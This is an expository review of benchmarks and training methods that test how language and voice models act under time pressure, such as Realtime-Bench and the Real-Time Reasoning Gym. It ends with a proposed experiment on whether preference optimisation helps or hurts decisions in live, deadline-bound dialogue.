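This favours models that reason at length before answering. It also hides a drawback of the long answers that preference optimisation can encourage. Measuring these drawbacks requires a rule for how much time passes while the model works.

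### Three clocks

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, compared three such rules:

- **Wall Clock:** the environment advances by the actual delay, including any time the request spends on the provider's servers.
- **Paused Clock:** the environment stops while the model thinks, then advances by one fixed step after each action. Choosing to wait still uses time.
- **Token Clock:** the environment advances in proportion to the number of tokens the model generates, counting both its reasoning and its output.

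Under the Token Clock, the delay is

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{\kappa},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\kappa$ is the number of tokens per simulated second. Tang and colleagues mostly used a rate of 64, so 640 tokens cost ten seconds.

The Wall Clock comes closest to what a user would experience, but its results depend on the provider's hardware and how busy the provider is. The Token Clock removes that variation, but it also removes real differences in speed, so a model that generates 200 tokens a second gets no advantage over one that generates 40. Models also split text into tokens differently, and Wen and colleagues warn that this can make comparisons between models unfair.

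Wen and colleagues tested how well token counts approximate time by running DeepSeek's models through the company's own service. Running time rose almost perfectly linearly with the token count, by 0.0473 seconds per token. At that speed, 640 tokens take about 30 seconds to generate, three times as long as under Tang and colleagues' rule. A Token Clock can therefore measure relative delay well for one family of models and still understate the actual wait.

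### Games that don't wait

Wen and colleagues' Real-Time Reasoning Gym (2025) consists of three simple video games. In Freeway, the model crosses a road full of moving cars. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears. In Overcooked, it prepares dishes with a partner who follows a script. The game advances after a fixed number of tokens, and if the model hasn't chosen a move by then, its character makes a default one. The snake keeps going straight, for example, and the cook stands still.

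The researchers compared three ways of using DeepSeek's models. A reactive agent chooses a move at every step, which leaves little time for planning. A planning agent reasons for as long as it needs, then outputs a series of moves. AgileThinker, the researchers' own system, runs two models at once. One plans without interruption, while the other reads the unfinished plan and picks the next move in time.

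The reactive agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. The planning agent scored 0.92 when each step allowed 32,000 tokens, but only 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. In one game, the planning agent steered the snake into a wall because it was following a plan for a position the snake had already left.

AgileThinker's scores also fell, but by less, to 0.50 on hard games and 0.58 with 4,000 tokens per step. It still did best when the researchers switched to the Wall Clock, although its lead over the reactive agent in Snake was small (0.45 against 0.37). Running two models at once uses more computation, which the scores don't take into account.

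The pace was extremely slow by conversational standards. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, even 4,000 tokens take about three minutes.

### Auctions, bookings and faster games

Tang and colleagues' tasks move much faster. Thirty run on imitation websites and twenty are games. In one, the model has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In another, it has to book cinema seats while their availability changes. The model can receive a new screenshot once per simulated second, along with a list of things it can click.

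Tang and colleagues tested 12 models under the Wall Clock, running each task three times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate in any run, at 44%. Astra was also the most consistent model, completing 36% of the tasks in all three runs at high reasoning effort.

Astra's average at that setting was 42.7%. If its chances had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only about 8% of them. It mostly succeeded at the same tasks each time and never succeeded at half of them.

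The researchers then tested six of the models under all three clocks. The table shows the results for two of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at low and high reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | Paused Clock | Token Clock | Wall Clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
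| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

At high effort, Opus completed 70% of the tasks when the environment waited, 30% when time passed with each token (the Token Clock), and 14% with actual delay (the Wall Clock). The 14% comes from the first of three Wall Clock runs, and Opus scored 12% in each of the other two. With 50 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 14 points, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 70% to 30%. Slow servers can't explain it either, because server speed doesn't affect the Token Clock. Opus could do many of these tasks but generated too many tokens before acting.

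More reasoning helped all six models under the Paused Clock. Under the Token Clock, it lowered Opus's score by 14 points but raised that of Kimi K3, an open model, from 24% to 36%. Tang and colleagues also describe the effect under the Wall Clock as mixed, but they compare only the first run. Averaged over all three runs, all six models did worse at high effort, by 2.7 to 7.3 points. Three other models, tested only under the Wall Clock, did better by less than 1.5 points. These differences are small, but extra reasoning clearly didn't bring the gains seen under the Paused Clock.

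The Token Clock's rate can also change which model scores higher. At low effort and 64 tokens per second, Opus beat Kimi K3 by 44% to 24%. At 128 tokens per second, which halves the time that passes per token, Opus scored 56% and Kimi 58%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 54% and 60% at every rate tested. A single Token Clock score is therefore hard to interpret without results at other rates.

Twenty-seven people also tried the tasks, and between them they made five attempts at each one. They succeeded in 72.0% of attempts at the games, while the best model succeeded in 31.7%. On the web tasks, however, people succeeded in 7.3% of attempts and Astra in 52.2%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, compared with every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds for the models, which helps explain why people did better at the games.

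Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to understand the unfamiliar rules of the web tasks. But participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, so the tasks were probably much harder than ordinary booking or shopping. A model that fails them might still be fast enough for everyday errands.

The researchers had Astra classify the failures under the Wall Clock, including its own. Among 2,326 failures with a clear cause, 19% came from reasoning for too long, 13% from acting or waiting at the wrong moment, and 9% from missing a change. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol closed two cancelled cruise departures on a booking site, but an update then reopened one. The model received the new screen six seconds later but moved on, leaving the cancelled cruise open for booking. An assistant can make the same kind of mistake in conversation when a user changes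 a detail it has already dealt with.

### Training under time pressure

A model can learn to make better use of limited time. Schneider and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on versions of Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game. They made three changes to ordinary reinforcement learning:

- the game kept moving while the model reasoned;
- each new state of the game appeared in the middle of the model's reasoning, so it could change its mind before acting;
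- the game became faster as training went on.

The game started with 1,600 tokens between steps. For a final interval of 50 tokens, the researchers multiplied the interval after every 40 of the 640 training updates by

$$\left(\frac{50}{1600}\right)^{40/640} \approx 0.805,$$

a reduction of about a fifth each time. At 64 tokens per second, 50 tokens would take 0.8 seconds.

In Snake at that speed, a model trained in a game that paused while it thought earned 2% of the available reward. Training in a game that kept moving raised this to 55%, adding new game states during reasoning raised it to 60%, and gradually increasing the speed raised it to 85%. On a version of Snake that the model hadn't trained on, the full method reached 60%.

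Schneider and colleagues also tested models on an unfamiliar version of Frogger in which the frog has to cross the road and return. They separated losses from acting too late from losses caused by a wrong move. These are the results at 50 tokens per step:

| Training | Lost by acting too late | Lost by a wrong move | Won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game waits for the model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
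| Full method | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The model trained without time pressure made no wrong moves, but it lost every game because a car hit the frog before the model acted. A fixed limit on reasoning made the model act in time, but its moves were often bad. The full method did better by adjusting how long the model reasoned.

The evidence comes from one small model and two simple games, with time measured only in tokens. Gradually increasing the speed also requires control over the environment, and a trainer could slow down a simulated user but not a person.

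### The gap between these tasks and conversation

These tests use games and web tasks, not conversations about what a person wants. The model is usually given the goal at the start, and the changes happen on a screen. Winning the auction shows that a model can act in time, but it doesn't require the model to find out whether the buyer would accept a different item or why the limit was $3,600.

The negotiations that Sehgal and colleagues studied are closer to conversation, although their clock doesn't count reasoning time. Telling the agents how much time remained led to many more deals but barely changed the value of their offers. After accounting for an offer's value and the deadline, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher when the agents knew how much time was left. Without time updates, the agents still made reasonable offers but rarely accepted one before the deadline.

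Follow-up experiments show that the form of the reminder also matters. Urgent wording sometimes worked better than an exact countdown, while repeating the original time limit didn't reliably help. Telling the agents to keep track of time themselves helped some models and made others perform worse. A dialogue test therefore has to specify what information about time the model receives, because a low score could otherwise reflect missing information instead of poor judgement.

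### Speech systems that listen while speaking

Researchers have done more work on timing in speech. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, so it has to decide whether to answer, keep talking or stay silent. Full-Duplex-Bench, a suite that several recent papers use, covers four situations, which *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes:

- the user pauses but hasn't finished, and the system should stay silent;
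- the user is still talking, and the system may say "mm-hmm" but shouldn't take over;
- the user finishes, and the system should answer;
- the user interrupts, and the system should respond.

The main score is how often the system takes the turn, which is good in the last two situations and bad in the first two. A later version adds background voices and remarks addressed to other people, and measures how quickly the system stops speaking or starts a new response.

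In recent results, systems are much better at starting to speak than at waiting. *D2* (2026) tested several settings of a speech system built on Qwen3-Omni. The system took its turn after 99.2% to 100% of completed messages and 99.5% of interruptions, usually within 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, but it stayed silent during only 19.0% to 25.5% of mid-message pauses. If the Lisbon couple said "we can spend" and stopped to think, it would probably start talking before they named an amount. Another system, BayLing-Duplex, stayed silent during 72.2% of the pauses but took more than five seconds to respond.

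Even these timing scores are hard to compare between suites. *TurnBench* (2026), which tested 14 systems on detecting interruptions and the ends of turns, points out that earlier benchmarks defined terms such as "interruption" differently from one another.

Good timing is also weak evidence of a good decision. A system could answer the couple half a second after they finish, recommend a hotel they can't afford, and fall silent as soon as they object. It would do well on turn-taking and interruptions despite giving bad advice.

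Some newer tests also check whether the system completes a task. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 customer-service tasks into spoken conversations. Voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio and no interruptions, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text with reasoning switched on, completed 85%. The difference can't be attributed to time pressure alone, because the voice systems used different models and had to understand speech.

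The xAI system completed the most tasks, by a small margin, but also interrupted users most often. OpenAI's system responded fastest, in 0.90 seconds, but usually reacted to sounds or speech it should have ignored. Comparing response times alone would not have shown xAI's lead in completed tasks.

These results are from early 2026, and newer systems appear to be much better. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 84.7% on English tasks for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, from a leaderboard run by Sierra, the company behind *τ-Voice*.

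### Changing a request while the system is busy

*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user interrupts with information that changes the answer. In one example, the user mentions avoiding caffeine, and the assistant acknowledges this but then recommends a drink that contains it. Other systems dropped an earlier requirement after the interruption, or addressed the new point but never finished the original request.

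None of the voice systems passed more than 50% of the tests. The researchers repeated 48 conversations without interruptions, using four systems, to find out how much of the difficulty came from the interruptions. Failures fell from 92 to 55, so the interruptions probably caused some of the errors, but the systems still failed often without them. The drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because the benchmark selects exchanges in which a system has already failed after an interruption.

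He and colleagues tested similar changes while an assistant was waiting for information. In 20 of their scenarios, the user makes five requests, and the tools that handle them take 5 to 60 seconds. While the tools run, the user may add a request, withdraw one, or ask for one result first. The researchers tested five commercial voice systems on 140 cases each, including some in which the user interrupts the assistant's report.

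When the user changed nothing, the systems reported all the required results in 80% of cases on average. This fell to 74% when the user withdrew a request, 68% when the user changed the priority, and 59% when the user added a request. The best overall score for complete results after a change was 55%. The system with that score got 75% to 80% on each kind of change separately, so the overall score probably counts only scenarios in which the system succeeded with all three.

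Following the new instruction and finishing the old ones were separate abilities. When a user added a request, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live always reported the new result but gave the complete set in only half of those cases. GPT Live 1.0 usually reported all the required results after a user withdrew a request, but in 60% of cases it also reported the withdrawn result.

GPT Live resumed best after an interruption, leaving out 3.5% of the information. The other four systems left out between 23% and 79%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because GPT Live had to run in real time, while the others used a simulated clock.

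These tests come closer to testing deliberation because the system has to change what it is doing. But the user states each change explicitly, so a system can pass without noticing that something is unclear, asking a useful question or deciding whether the answer would be worth the wait.

### A worked design for dialogue

The following design combines parts of these tests and is not a published experiment. It is meant to show whether preference optimisation improves decisions in live conversation, and whether an offline test would have predicted the result.

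The main test compares two copies of one model, one from before preference optimisation and one from after, with the same reasoning settings. A third copy could be trained to imitate the preferred responses for as many updates as the preference-optimised copy received. Comparing those two would help distinguish the effect of learning from preferences from the effect of extra training.

Each task has a simulated user, a goal that a program can check, and a deadline. The Lisbon couple want three nights for no more than 600 euros and have 180 seconds before a cheap fare expires. They mention the budget only if the assistant asks or suggests a plan that costs too much. After 45 seconds, they tell the assistant they have just learned that they can't leave before Friday. In other tasks, nothing changes or no question is needed, so an assistant can't do well by constantly revising its plan or asking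 for more details.

Timed changes like these are practical. The simulator from He and colleagues delivered the planned behaviour at the right stage in 699 of 700 conversations. Both model copies should see the remaining time at every turn, because Sehgal and colleagues found that this information can greatly affect the outcome.

Both copies do the same tasks in three conditions:

- **Stored history:** the model receives a recorded conversation that ends just after the new fact and writes one reply. A judge model also compares the two copies' replies, as in an offline preference benchmark.
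- **Live with a Paused Clock:** the simulated user reacts to each reply. Time passes while the user reads and types, but not while the model works.
- **Live with a Token Clock:** this condition is the same, except that every 64 tokens the model generates also cost one second.

Suppose the assistant uses 3,840 tokens on its first plan, which has the couple leaving on Thursday. With the Paused Clock, the couple receive the plan immediately and can read it before they learn about Friday. With the Token Clock, the plan arrives after 60 seconds, when it is out of date. An ordinary chat model can't read the message about Friday until it has finished its reply, so it has to start the plan again with less time left.

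Four outcomes cover different parts of the decision:

- **Goal reached:** the final plan meets every requirement before the deadline.
- **Revision after new facts:** the next plan takes account of the new fact and still respects the earlier ones.
- **Useful questions:** the question reveals a requirement that affects the plan. The tester counts needless questions separately.
- **Delay:** the total time the user spends waiting, including the longest single wait.

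The stored-history condition can show whether one reply takes account of the new fact, but not whether the user reaches the goal. Revision is therefore the fairest measure to compare directly with the live conditions. For the other outcomes, the tester can check whether the copy the judge prefers also does better live.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
| --- | --- |
| After training against before, in one condition | The effect of preference optimisation in that kind of test |
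| Paused Clock against stored history | The combined effect of user reactions and the model's own earlier replies |
| Token Clock against Paused Clock | The cost of the time the model spends generating tokens |
| Training's effect with the Token Clock against its effect with the Paused Clock | Whether training changed how well the model copes with that cost |

In a hypothetical example, preference optimisation raises the share of goals reached from 50% to 60% with the Paused Clock but lowers it from 45% to 40% with the Token Clock. The trained model makes better decisions when it has unlimited time, but it loses 20 percentage points when time passes, while the original model loses 5. Longer answers alone could cause this reversal. An offline win rate might correctly predict the improvement with the Paused Clock but not the decline with the Token Clock.

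Detecting a difference between 60% and 50%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, requires

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4 + 0.5\times0.5)}{0.1^2} \approx 385$$

independent conversations for each copy in each condition. The last comparison in the table involves four groups instead of two, so detecting a 10-point change there would take about 770 in each.

Repeating a small set of tasks would provide less information than using a different task for each conversation. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Astra's results on the same task correlated at about 0.81 between runs. If conversations were that consistent, the 385 conversations from running 55 tasks seven times would estimate one model's success rate only about as precisely as 66 independent conversations. Using the same tasks for both copies recovers some of the lost precision, because differences in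 difficulty partly cancel, but 385 different tasks would still be much better.

People should then complete a subset of the tasks, since simulated users may be too cooperative or react differently to waiting. Participants can use a version of the Token Clock if the software holds each reply until the calculated delay has passed. This works only if the model can generate at least 64 tokens per second, because a slower model would still be generating its reply when the delay ended. The Paused Clock has no true equivalent with people, because they still have to wait when the software stops the countdown.

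With 100 human conversations per copy, the margin of error for the difference in success rates would be nearly 14 percentage points. That sample would be large enough to detect a large disagreement between simulated users and people, but not to confirm a 10-point improvement.
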